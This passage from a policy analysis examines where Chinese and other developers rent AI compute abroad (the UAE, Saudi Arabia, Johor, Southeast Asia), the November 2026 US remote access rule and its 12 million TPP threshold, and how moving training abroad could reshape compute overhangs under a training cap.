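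Saudi Arabia has also continued building. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), but its first fundraising target is $2.5 billion. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

The war also tied the UAE more closely to Washington. BIS cited the country's help during the American operation against Iran as one reason for the July rule. The UAE also needs American air defenses to protect its data centers, which gives it another reason not to use those centers against American wishes.

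### Why data centers went to Johor

Singapore was the obvious place to build data centers in Southeast Asia, but it has little land and a limited supply of electricity. Its government paused approvals for new ones in 2019 and resumed them in 2022 with strict limits. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, had cheap land and spare power. Fiber between the two adds negligible delay, so a company could keep its network connections and regional office in Singapore and put its servers in Johor.

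Customers were also moving away from Hong Kong. American security concerns led companies to redirect undersea cables that would have landed there, and several Western AI services don't officially sell to consumers in the city. The chief executive of NTT Global Data Centers, one of the world's largest operators, told Asia Times that most customers with a choice prefer Singapore and its neighbors. So Johor would probably have grown even without American chip controls, though the controls gave Chinese companies another reason to go there.

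The data center company DayOne began in 2022 as the international subsidiary, in Singapore, of the Chinese company GDS, which still owns a quarter of it. DayOne now also operates in Indonesia and Thailand. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that BIS has promised to favor, has considered a multibillion-dollar deal for DayOne, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*. At a Johor data center, a company such as DayOne may own only the building and the power equipment, while a cloud company owns the chips and a third company uses them, so replacing a Chinese shareholder in the building with an Emirati one would do little to change who trains models there.

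### Permits and prosecutions in Southeast Asia

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. It acted days after reports that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

The permit rule deals with smuggling and applies when a chip leaves Malaysia, so it doesn't affect a Chinese developer that rents one in Johor and takes home only the trained model. Malaysia could have required data centers to identify their tenants, but that would have threatened the business that many of them were built for. The permit rule let the government address American complaints about diversion without harming their business much.

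Singapore relies more on criminal law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The case involves servers worth about $390 million that went on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it doesn't want companies to use deception to evade them from its territory. As in Malaysia, this approach is better suited to stopping false shipping papers than honest rental contracts.

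About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year came from Singapore, according to Asia Times. That share overstates how many of the chips are in the country. Nvidia said of earlier figures that it invoices many customers in Singapore but their chips go elsewhere. Singapore's officials can therefore investigate the companies behind a large volume of trade, but most of the machines are outside their jurisdiction.

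Thailand's controls on exports that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction offer little basis for questioning a company that rents computing power for AI. Indonesia has long lacked a comprehensive law on strategic exports. Neither country's trade controls would have required the operators of Moonshot's alleged servers or INF Tech's cluster to report who was training a model on them.

American rules did little to fill this gap. On paper, the license requirement for advanced chips applied worldwide, but in mid-2026 BIS was enforcing it only for certain countries and for companies with parents in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Saudi Arabia was covered because it is on an older list of places that raise missile concerns, but Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were not. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy thousands of Blackwells without BIS review, while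 Humain had to wait months for permission. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a November rule has since extended license requirements to five more countries.

### A survey of 775 data centers outside the United States

The most systematic evidence on American reach comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which examines how often a foreign data center has an operator that another government can give orders to. Under international law, a state can regulate both what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. The US government can therefore make demands of Microsoft in Jakarta, even though Indonesia has authority over the building.

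Researchers used an AI tool to search for projects in 193 countries, checked the original sources by hand and ran ordinary searches where the tool found nothing. They collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, by the third quarter of 2024. They recorded who operated each one, who paid for it and who supplied the hardware. Because chip counts are public for few projects, they used investment as a rough substitute for compute.

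The largest differences are between the number of projects and their value:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. The survey counts operators, which may not own the building or the chips. Most of the Chinese share is inside China. Elsewhere, projects operated by Chinese companies account for only about 1 percent of the value.

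Chip supply is even more concentrated. Every AI project whose processors are known used American-designed chips. This is strong evidence of dependence, though companies that buy Nvidia chips are more likely to advertise them than companies that use Huawei's.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's compute. They add the 54 percent of capacity located in the United States to 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The sum effectively treats every unidentified operator as non-American. If American companies run the same share of those projects as of the identified ones, about 75 percent, the total rises to nearly 89 percent. But the survey probably misses many Chinese data centers, and counting them would lower the total.

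The data also predate the Gulf agreements and much of Johor's growth. Oracle's work for ByteDance and OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi fit the pattern of American operators running the most expensive sites, but Aolani and Datasection do not. An average from 2024 can't show whether a particular Chinese tenant now rents from an American company.

A legal claim may also be hard to enforce. If Washington orders an American company to disconnect a customer and the host government orders it to continue, the company has to disobey one of them. Richardson and colleagues expect governments to settle such conflicts by negotiation, as they have in disputes over access to data that American cloud companies store abroad.

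### Comparing six hosts

None of the six main hosts in the two regions has capped the size of training runs, and all six depend on American chips for large AI clusters. They differ more in who runs the clusters, what the government checks, and whether the United States reviewed chip sales as Chinese rentals grew.

| Host | Large operators | Checks in the host country | US license for chips, late summer 2026 |
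|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42 with American companies | Customer checks promised to Washington | Yes, except for approved buyers |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, state-backed | Conditions of Humain's license | Yes |
| Malaysia | Oracle and foreign companies | Permits for moving chips out | Only with a parent in China or another restricted country |
| Singapore | American clouds and local companies | Fraud prosecutions, strategic export law | Same as Malaysia |
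| Thailand | American clouds and local companies | Export controls related to weapons | Same as Malaysia |
| Indonesia | Local and foreign companies | No comprehensive strategic export law | Same as Malaysia |

By these tests, the UAE is closer to an extension of American control than a refuge from it. Saudi Arabia has less American involvement in operating its data centers but still needs permission for each large purchase. Malaysia was the closest to a refuge for Chinese companies, mainly because the US government allowed it. Oracle could serve ByteDance there without breaking American law.

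### Sovereignty and investment

Host governments have their own reasons for wanting data centers. The UAE wants to earn less of its income from oil, and Peng Xiao has presented AI services as a possible export. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. According to Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

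Malaysia's case is similar, since data centers bring in foreign money and tenants that might otherwise go to Thailand or Indonesia. Malaysia also depends on trade with both the United States and China, so it can reasonably object to policing China on Washington's behalf, particularly when American companies profit from the same tenants. It is interested in using Huawei chips for national data to avoid relying entirely on one foreign supplier.

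Host countries find it hard to win both investment and independence. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government may build a data center at home to protect its sovereignty and then hire an American company to run it. The most capable facilities are the most likely to have American operators. They suggest that some countries would do better to spend the money on AI applications or worker training, or to negotiate with the foreign companies over how they run the sites.

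Building at home also carries risks. In the survey, 30 percent of Malaysian projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. Among countries with more than ten projects and several reported setbacks, only Russia had a higher rate.

Still, a host government can tax the site, send police into it or shut off its electricity. These powers help the government stop someone else's training run more than they help it carry out its own, because it can't replace the chips without American cooperation.

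The Gulf states also have bargaining power, because an American president might hesitate to cut off a country that is financing American AI companies. BIS puts Emirati investments in the United States at more than $1 trillion. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services in November 2026, while regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

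### A training run that Washington opposed

If a foreign developer starts a frontier training run in one of these countries on a cluster that an American company operates, the US government can probably stop it quickly. The president can use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies to serve a particular foreign customer, and the operator can disconnect that customer within hours. The host government might protest, but it would have trouble running the cluster without the operator's staff and software.

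If a foreign company owns the chips, Washington has slower methods. It can refuse to license more chips, stop Nvidia from supporting the existing ones, or put the operator on the Entity List. None of these turns off a chip, so a 90-day training run could finish before a lack of spare parts became a serious problem.

Clusters in these countries could match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Once installed, Humain's 35,000 GB300s could do that much 16-bit training in four and a half months. If the Johor campus that Epoch AI studied holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, all of them together could do it in about three weeks. The owner of the Johor chips is unknown. The United States could stop a run there almost immediately if the owner is Oracle, but it would need Malaysia's help if the owner is a company without American ties.

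Malaysia would probably give that help if the United States firmly demanded it. Malaysia could cut off a data center's power the same day, and refusing would endanger the chip supply of every other data center in the country. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would risk losing both their chip supply and American military support. Huawei could not replace the lost chips, because its estimated output for 2026 is smaller than what Stargate UAE alone would hold.

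A host could defy Washington once, using chips it already had, but it couldn't keep doing so over several generations of models, because after two or three years without new chips it would have fallen well behind.

Washington is more likely to miss a training run than to lose a confrontation over one. Six days after Moonshot released K3, the White House accused the company of acquiring servers in Thailand. By then, a cutoff could no longer have prevented the model's training. Southeast Asian operators had no general duty to report customers like Moonshot, so American officials could easily have learned about a run from the press.

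The Gulf would be an especially poor choice for an American developer trying to escape a cap at home. OpenAI and Oracle would still be American companies in Abu Dhabi, and G42 may soon be one too. A new company with foreign owners could try to rent from Humain instead, but it would depend on a supplier that needs US government approval for its next shipment of chips.

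## What the American remote access rule of November 2026 does

Until November 2026, a data center operator in Johor or Bangkok could rent ten thousand American chips to a Chinese company without US government approval. The remote access rule now requires a license for such a deal. It applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is far less than any Chinese rental that reporters have described in detail.

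### From a warning in 2025 to a rule in 2026

When BIS dropped the diffusion framework in May 2025, it issued guidance on models trained abroad for Chinese companies. It warned chip sellers that they might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that someone would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered chips already abroad and help from Americans. BIS published a list of suspicious signs, such as a buyer who can't show that its data center has enough power and cooling for the chips it orders.

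This guidance did not restrict ordinary rentals. Few deals would have met the second condition, because a seller rarely knows what a tenant's customers will do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

The Remote Access Security Act would go much further. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access to that list. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

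That same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) attached conditions on remote use to sales of the H200 to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must describe how the buyer will keep military and weapons-related users from reaching the chips remotely. It must also name any intended cloud customers in China, Cuba, Belarus and certain other countries. These conditions did not cover chips in Malaysia, but they made remote use part of a chip's export license, as the November rule does.

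BIS's broader plans stalled when it withdrew its draft global chip rule in March. In June it had to confirm that even the existing headquarters test still applied outside China, as the title of Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) indicates. The test dated from November 2023 and remained "fully in force," according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Companies had some reason to doubt this because the diffusion framework had restated parts of the older guidance, and BIS had then said it wouldn't enforce the framework.

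By August, after the White House accused Moonshot of using servers in Thailand, BIS's enforcement staff were reviewing Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia chips. Renting was generally legal then, so to establish a violation the staff would have needed to find something else, such as a disguised purchase, a hidden Chinese parent or a military user. BIS does not appear to have published any findings.

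Critics said the Commerce Department was doing too little. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the new rule could help the department answer them. Much of the criticism concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

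BIS released the rule on November 16 without asking for comments first, and it took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*) that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. BIS still has to explain the rule to companies and decide on their applications.

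### When a deal needs a license

The rule requires a license from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip if they know that it will go into a data center that gives a company based in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. It doesn't declare that renting a chip is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* therefore concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

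The headquarters test applies to the customer, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it includes a tenant that rents through a reseller. The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, needs a license at that point, even if they had no part in the original sale.

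According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold covers "linked data centers," meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two such sites. American export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption here, so putting the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule either.

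It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each company or to all of them together, which matters a great deal to operators with many small tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to access for "companies." If the threshold applies to each company, ten Chinese start-ups could rent 700 H100s apiece in the same building without a license. If it applies to all of them together, two such start-ups would exceed it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and expects how to add up TPP to be a major subject of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

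Above the threshold, the rule covers every use except commercial recommender systems. This includes running finished models, which the diffusion framework would have allowed.

BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company that tries to buy a Blackwell chip faces a presumption of denial. At least on paper, Washington still treats renting out the best chips more leniently than selling them.

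A second license requirement applies to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, as Stan describes.

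That exemption doesn't extend to the rule on Chinese customers. Oracle can receive chips in Johor without a country license, but it still needs permission to serve ByteDance there above the threshold.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the newly restricted countries to get outside factories to make advanced chips for them. Without this part, a Chinese-backed company could have set up a design firm in Singapore and ordered its own chips from Taiwan.

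### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay under 12 million. For Blackwell chips equivalent to 2.5 H100s each, the limit is about 300.

TPP also gives the arithmetic speed directly. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 1.5 million trillion operations per second. A tenant that used all of that at 40 percent utilization for 90 days would perform:

1.5 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP

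With 16-bit numbers, the total would be half that, 2.3 × 10^24. The table shows how long a tenant just below the threshold would need for runs of different sizes.

| Training run | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2's pretraining, 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 58 days | 116 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP | 6 months | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 years | 11 years |

So a Chinese company could still repeat the pretraining of Moonshot's best model of 2025 without its supplier needing a license. Matching the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would take about five months. The company could not realistically train a model near today's frontier on a single rental of this size.

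The limit has to be low to catch developers who use chips efficiently, but it also covers a lot of other business. A bank or carmaker in Shanghai might want 1,000 H100s to run a customer service system, and its supplier would now need a license. The diffusion framework would have let any buyer outside the restricted countries receive more than twice the limit each year without a license.

All of the reported deals far exceed the limit. The two smallest, INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia and ByteDance's in Norway, are each more than seven times the limit. Tencent's cluster at Datasection is about 50 times the limit, and ByteDance's with Oracle would be more than 800 times the limit if it reached its forecast size.

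### One operator in Johor

If a Malaysian company with no Chinese shareholders wants to buy 2,000 B200s for a data center in Johor, its server supplier now needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia. A year ago, the supplier could have shipped them without one. American law applies even if the supplier is Taiwanese, since the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips that are the direct product of American technology.

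The supplier asks who the tenants will be. One is a Singapore company that wants to rent 500 of the chips, which total almost 20 million TPP, for a year. The operator asks for the company's ownership records and finds that its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The supplier now knows that the chips will give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, so the sale needs a license on that ground as well. BIS might approve the shipment on condition that the operator turn this tenant away.

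To keep the tenant, the operator could offer 300 chips. It could also put another 300 in a second building, but BIS would count the chips together if the two buildings share work over a network. Or the tenant might explain that it runs a shopping app and needs the chips to recommend products, which would make the rental exempt.

Suppose the operator accepts that explanation, and six months later the tenant uses the same 500 chips to train a language model. Because the use has changed, the operator needs a license before it knowingly lets the training continue. To detect such a change, it might compare the tenant's network traffic and power use with what a recommender system would normally produce, or include a right of inspection in the lease. A tenant that mixes the two kinds of work would be much harder to detect, especially now that some recommender systems resemble language models.

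If the Hangzhou company was already renting the 500 chips when BIS published the rule, the operator has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it has only applied by then, it will still "face future export restrictions," so it might reasonably fear losing its next shipment because BIS was slow to answer.

### What an operator doesn't know

The license requirement for Chinese customers depends on whether the operator knows it is serving one, and export law counts willful blindness as knowledge. An operator that leases 5,000 chips to a month-old Singapore firm with no employees can't plead ignorance. But an operator could do everything BIS could expect, lease 400 chips to a firm with plausible local directors, and still be serving a developer in Shenzhen.

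The separate requirement for the five countries matters because it lets BIS review those shipments whether or not the exporter suspects anything. In Japan or Norway, the exporter needs a license only if it knows about the Chinese customer, so a careless exporter could ship the chips without BIS learning of the deal. If hidden Chinese tenants turn up in another country, the Commerce Secretary can add that country to the list, but this helps only with later shipments.

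A Chinese founder can also move a company to Singapore, sell shares to foreign investors and keep most of the engineers in Beijing. If the move is genuine, the company no longer has to be treated as Chinese under a test based on headquarters and ultimate parent, even though its work may not have changed. The rule requires operators to look into direct and indirect ownership or control, so a company that moved only on paper should not pass. Cases between these two leave a lot of room for legal argument.

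A patient developer could also rent from many operators. Ten separate clusters of 750 H100s would give it 7,500 chips, and none of the operators would cross the threshold if their sites weren't linked. Training one model across these clusters would be less efficient than training it on a single large one. But they would work quite well for reinforcement learning, because much of that work consists of a model attempting tasks repeatedly, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication. They would also work well for small experiments and for answering users' questions.

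### The American exception

A Chinese company that wants 20,000 linked chips can still try to rent them in Virginia. The rule covers data centers "wherever located," but it requires a license only for exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't require one when Nvidia sells chips to an American cloud company for use in the United States.

The result is odd if the purpose is to keep Chinese developers from training on American chips, but easier to defend if Washington would rather have those developers train where American agencies can watch them and a court can order the operator to cut them off. BIS hasn't given that reason. It may have lacked the power to do more, since the 2018 law is about exports.

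The risk of surveillance may deter large Chinese companies, but price and supply could still attract smaller ones. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS authority over these rentals too. President Trump's 2021 order already allows the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, but the department has not finished the rule it proposed in 2024.

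### Whether BIS has the authority

The legal basis for applying the rule to new shipments looks solid. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise unrestricted goods when the exporter knows they are meant for a forbidden use, such as a missile program. Placing a condition on chip exports about who will use the data center is similar.

Chips that are already installed are a harder case. Export regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user. If an operator takes on a Chinese tenant after the rule, BIS can say that the use has changed. But if the tenant has been there since 2025 and carries on as before, neither the end use nor the end user has changed. This may explain why the 90-day provision threatens the operator with future export restrictions instead of calling continued service a violation. An operator that needs new chips every year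 will take that threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants might ignore it.

Companies would find it difficult to challenge the rule in court. The 2018 law exempts BIS's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which businesses usually use to challenge federal regulations. The exemption also allowed BIS to issue the rule without the usual public comment period. A company could still argue that BIS had acted outside its legal authority, and the 2009 letter, in which BIS said computing was a service its rules did not cover, would support that argument. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the basis for it.

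### Were some earlier rentals already illegal?

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about data centers that served Chinese companies before November. Its doubts are well founded, though it has a motive to raise them because some of its clients would have to pay if BIS were right.

Some earlier arrangements were clearly illegal. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought advanced chips without a license after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023, it broke the rules, even if it called the purchase a lease. The same would be true if the buyer was a local company acting only as a front.

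The dispute is about cases in between. Suppose an operator ordered 10,000 chips for one Chinese customer, who chose the model, paid in advance and took the whole cluster for the chips' expected useful life. BIS could argue that this customer was the real end user when the chips were shipped, and that the seller needed a license. The argument has some merit, because the 2009 letter concerned machines that many customers shared, which are very different from a dedicated AI cluster.

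The claim that a license was already necessary seems weak for an ordinary lease, in which the operator owned the chips, carried the risk and could rent them to someone else afterward. BIS knew for years that companies were relying on its letters, and the press was writing about large Chinese leases in Malaysia. BIS could have withdrawn the letters at any time. It now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," which suggests that the old controls did not reach as far.

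The maximum civil fine under the 2018 law is at least twice the value of the transaction, so an operator that bought $100 million of chips for a Chinese tenant could be fined $200 million. To apply for one of the new licenses within the 90 days, the operator has to tell BIS about the tenant it has been serving. If it thinks BIS might use the application as evidence, it may prefer to end the lease quietly or say nothing. BIS could fix this problem by promising not to pursue ordinary leases that operators disclose by the deadline.

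### The work for BIS

BIS was short of staff and money before it took on this rule. It now also has to review shipments to five more countries, including some of Asia's busiest data center markets, and applications for individual Chinese tenants. It also receives the monthly reports on shipments to American companies.

A small team could study each of the few dozen clusters that probably account for most of the compute Chinese companies rent. Finding operators who should have applied and didn't is harder, because it requires tracing the owners of companies in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Caribbean. A backlog would hurt honest operators first, because they are the ones waiting for an answer.

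BIS can also penalize governments that tolerate evasion. Besides import restrictions, it could downgrade a country's status in the export control system, put individual companies on the Entity List, or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. These are strong threats, but carrying them out requires evidence of what is happening inside particular buildings, which inspectors would have to collect.

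### The rush before the rule

Chinese companies had plenty of warning of the rule. The House vote was in January, and by the spring, Tan reported, they were already reserving capacity in Southeast Asia on long contracts. The White House made its accusation against Moonshot in July, and Tencent's large deal with Oracle followed in October, a month before the rule.

Demand for compute was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much of this was a rush to beat the rule. Rushing may not have gained companies much. The rule applies to existing services, so a long contract signed in October gives no exemption. Chips that had not yet shipped still need a license, though there is a 30-day allowance for some shipments that were already on their way. Companies whose chips were installed and running by November gained the most from hurrying, because Washington has fewer ways to stop them.

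The rule creates difficulties for operators such as Nscale, which is British and so can't use the exemption for American companies. Its plan to lease about 6,000 GB300s to Tencent in Indonesia would need approval for both the country and the customer. CFi.CN has described the tighter controls as a threat to Nscale's financing. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving money set aside for Nvidia hardware to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne, although Beijing had been urging them to do so long before November.

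Host countries also have reason to complain, because an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without a license while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. That may push local business toward the American companies, which suits the US government but undercuts the reason many governments wanted data centers. The five countries can't easily resist, since refusing to cooperate would risk the licenses their own companies now need.

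Beijing objected within a day. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua, which is China's usual term for American laws that apply to companies outside the United States. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures days before a meeting between the two presidents, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ministry also left room for a deal, and Global Times quotes it as saying the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders.

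Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. They were friendly, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions could strain the truce between the two countries. Washington suspended export rules in 2025 to restore rare earth supplies, so it might suspend this one too. Because the rule is interim and open for comment, Washington could easily soften it without admitting a retreat.

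### Signs that the rule is working

Some evidence should arrive soon after February 17. Press reports alone describe seven large deals, each of which would need a license to continue or begin. If BIS receives only a few applications while the data centers in Johor keep drawing as much power as before, either the operators have quickly found other tenants or many are not complying. BIS could publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals without naming anyone. The total TPP approved would also be useful, since granting every application would leave Chinese companies with as much compute as before.

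Prices would be a measure of the rule's effect that is harder to manipulate. If Chinese companies lose access abroad, they should bid more for the Nvidia chips inside China, where Moonshot allegedly agreed to pay several times the American rate even before the rule. Rents in Johor should fall, or at least rise more slowly than elsewhere, as operators look for new tenants. If neither happens, the rule probably hasn't changed much.

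A few Chinese customers leasing just below the threshold, at 280 or 300 Blackwells, are to be expected, but dozens of them with similar contracts and the same network equipment would suggest that larger companies are splitting their orders. A jump in server exports from Malaysia to China would be worse, because Washington could no longer have those chips switched off.

The most important evidence will take longer to appear. The next Chinese models might arrive later than planned, or their developers might report training them on Huawei's chips or on fewer Nvidia chips. Even then, it would be hard to attribute either change to the rule, because Beijing is also pressing companies to give up American chips. The clearest evidence would be if a developer like ByteDance, which apparently rents more chips abroad than anyone else, fell behind Chinese rivals that had always trained at home. The most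 likely explanation would then be the loss of its rented chips.

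## Whether training abroad creates regional overhangs

A compute overhang is the unused capacity that builds up when a law limits training but not chip purchases. Most writers on overhangs assume a single limit that covers everyone. If developers can train abroad, chips can accumulate in one country while training happens in another, so the size of any later jump depends on how much training has already moved abroad.

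### From missing software to capped training runs

The overhang argument predates today's AI models. Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), which summarizes a talk with Carl Shulman, discusses what would follow the first human-level AI. If hardware had been the last obstacle, that system would need nearly all the computing power its builders could afford, leaving little for more copies. If software had been the last obstacle, hardware would have kept improving while researchers searched for the missing idea. Whoever found it could run many copies at once, and progress could suddenly become very fast. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses its title term for this second case.

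By 2023 the debate was about pauses, in which a law limits training. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) opposes a pause partly because chip research would probably continue during it. Computing power per dollar had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause in training. Belrose expected governments to lift a pause hurriedly, which would let developers use the whole gain at once.

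In a 2023 statement quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for speed because reaching human-level AI sooner would probably make later progress more gradual, "due to less of a compute overhang." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that the idea is "practically a non sequitur," because building AI early doesn't make it safe. They add that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair complaint about Altman's consistency, but it doesn't refute the argument, since more hardware would make a later overhang bigger.

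Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), also from AI Impacts, examines when a limit on training would lead to rapid progress later. The limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it, and they must then be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. If they resume at their old pace, a two-year pause delays progress by two years and no jump follows. Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere between full catch-up and none.

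Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would get around a pause by training remotely on hardware in countries without one. But evasion causes a jump only if it starts late, because a developer that rents chips in Malaysia from the month a cap takes effect keeps growing at roughly its old pace.

### Where the spare chips end up

If restricted developers immediately rent chips abroad, few chips sit idle, and ending the limit changes little because the developers have already trained larger models. The nearest example is Chinese firms, which rent roughly one million H100-equivalents. The government that set the limit avoids a sudden jump in capabilities, but progress continues steadily in places where it may have no inspectors.

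A country's stock of chips keeps growing if its companies buy more to serve users while obeying a cap on large training runs. Meanwhile, developers in uncapped countries can train bigger models and may take the lead. This also makes the cap more likely to end abruptly. Stein-Perlman lists a "Sputnik moment," when a rival's success frightens a government, among the things that could end a limit overnight. A worldwide cap would give governments less reason to panic.

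A host country can develop an overhang without any cap of its own if operators fill it with chips bought to run finished models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommender systems, cheaper language models, robotics and much else. Large clusters can also pass quickly from one user to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

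Chips that serve paying customers are harder to redirect than idle ones because the operator would lose that income. A developer or government would need a strong reason to pay for the switch. Sandberg's kind of overhang, though, requires no training. A host with a million H100s could hold about 14,000 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, at roughly 70 chips each. If somebody published or stole the weights of a much stronger model of that size, the host could run about as many copies of it almost immediately.

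### A two-year cap in numbers

A simple calculation shows how displacement affects the jump. Suppose a region has 1 million H100-equivalents and a host country has 200,000. Both stocks would triple every year, about as fast as Epoch AI estimates the world's stock grew in 2025. In each place, the largest run uses a tenth of the chips for 90 days. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, the region's largest run uses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

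The region's government freezes training runs at that size for two years. Companies buy as many chips as before but put a share of the new ones, *d*, in the host country. Without displacement the region would end up with 9 million chips, 8 million of them new, so after two years:

chips at home = 9 − 8*d* million

chips in the host country = 1.8 + 8*d* million

When the cap ends, the largest training run in the home country can grow in proportion to the chips there. The largest run worldwide grows less, because developers have already trained larger models in the host country.

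| Share of new chips displaced | Chips at home | Chips in host country | Jump in largest run at home | Jump in largest run anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 million | 1.8 million | 9.0 times | 5.0 times |
| 10% | 8.2 million | 2.6 million | 8.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 7.0 million | 3.8 million | 7.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 5.0 million | 5.8 million | 5.0 times | None |
| 100% | 1.0 million | 9.8 million | None | None |

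Moving even a small share of new chips abroad shrinks the worldwide jump a lot, because each chip that moves raises the record abroad and reduces the stock at home. If 14 percent move, the average leakage rate in the carbon studies, the worldwide jump is 2.7 times, and above 45 percent there is no worldwide jump. The region can still have a fivefold jump when half the new chips have gone abroad, which matters if its government worries about what its own companies will do.

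The host country takes the lead even if no training moves there. It starts with a fifth of the region's chips, but its largest training run exceeds the cap after about 18 months. A government that expected to keep its lead through a two-year cap would therefore need to know how fast the host was adding computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. At that rate, a ninefold jump equals about a year and a half of normal scaling. The jump would add to gains from any better training methods developers had found under the cap.

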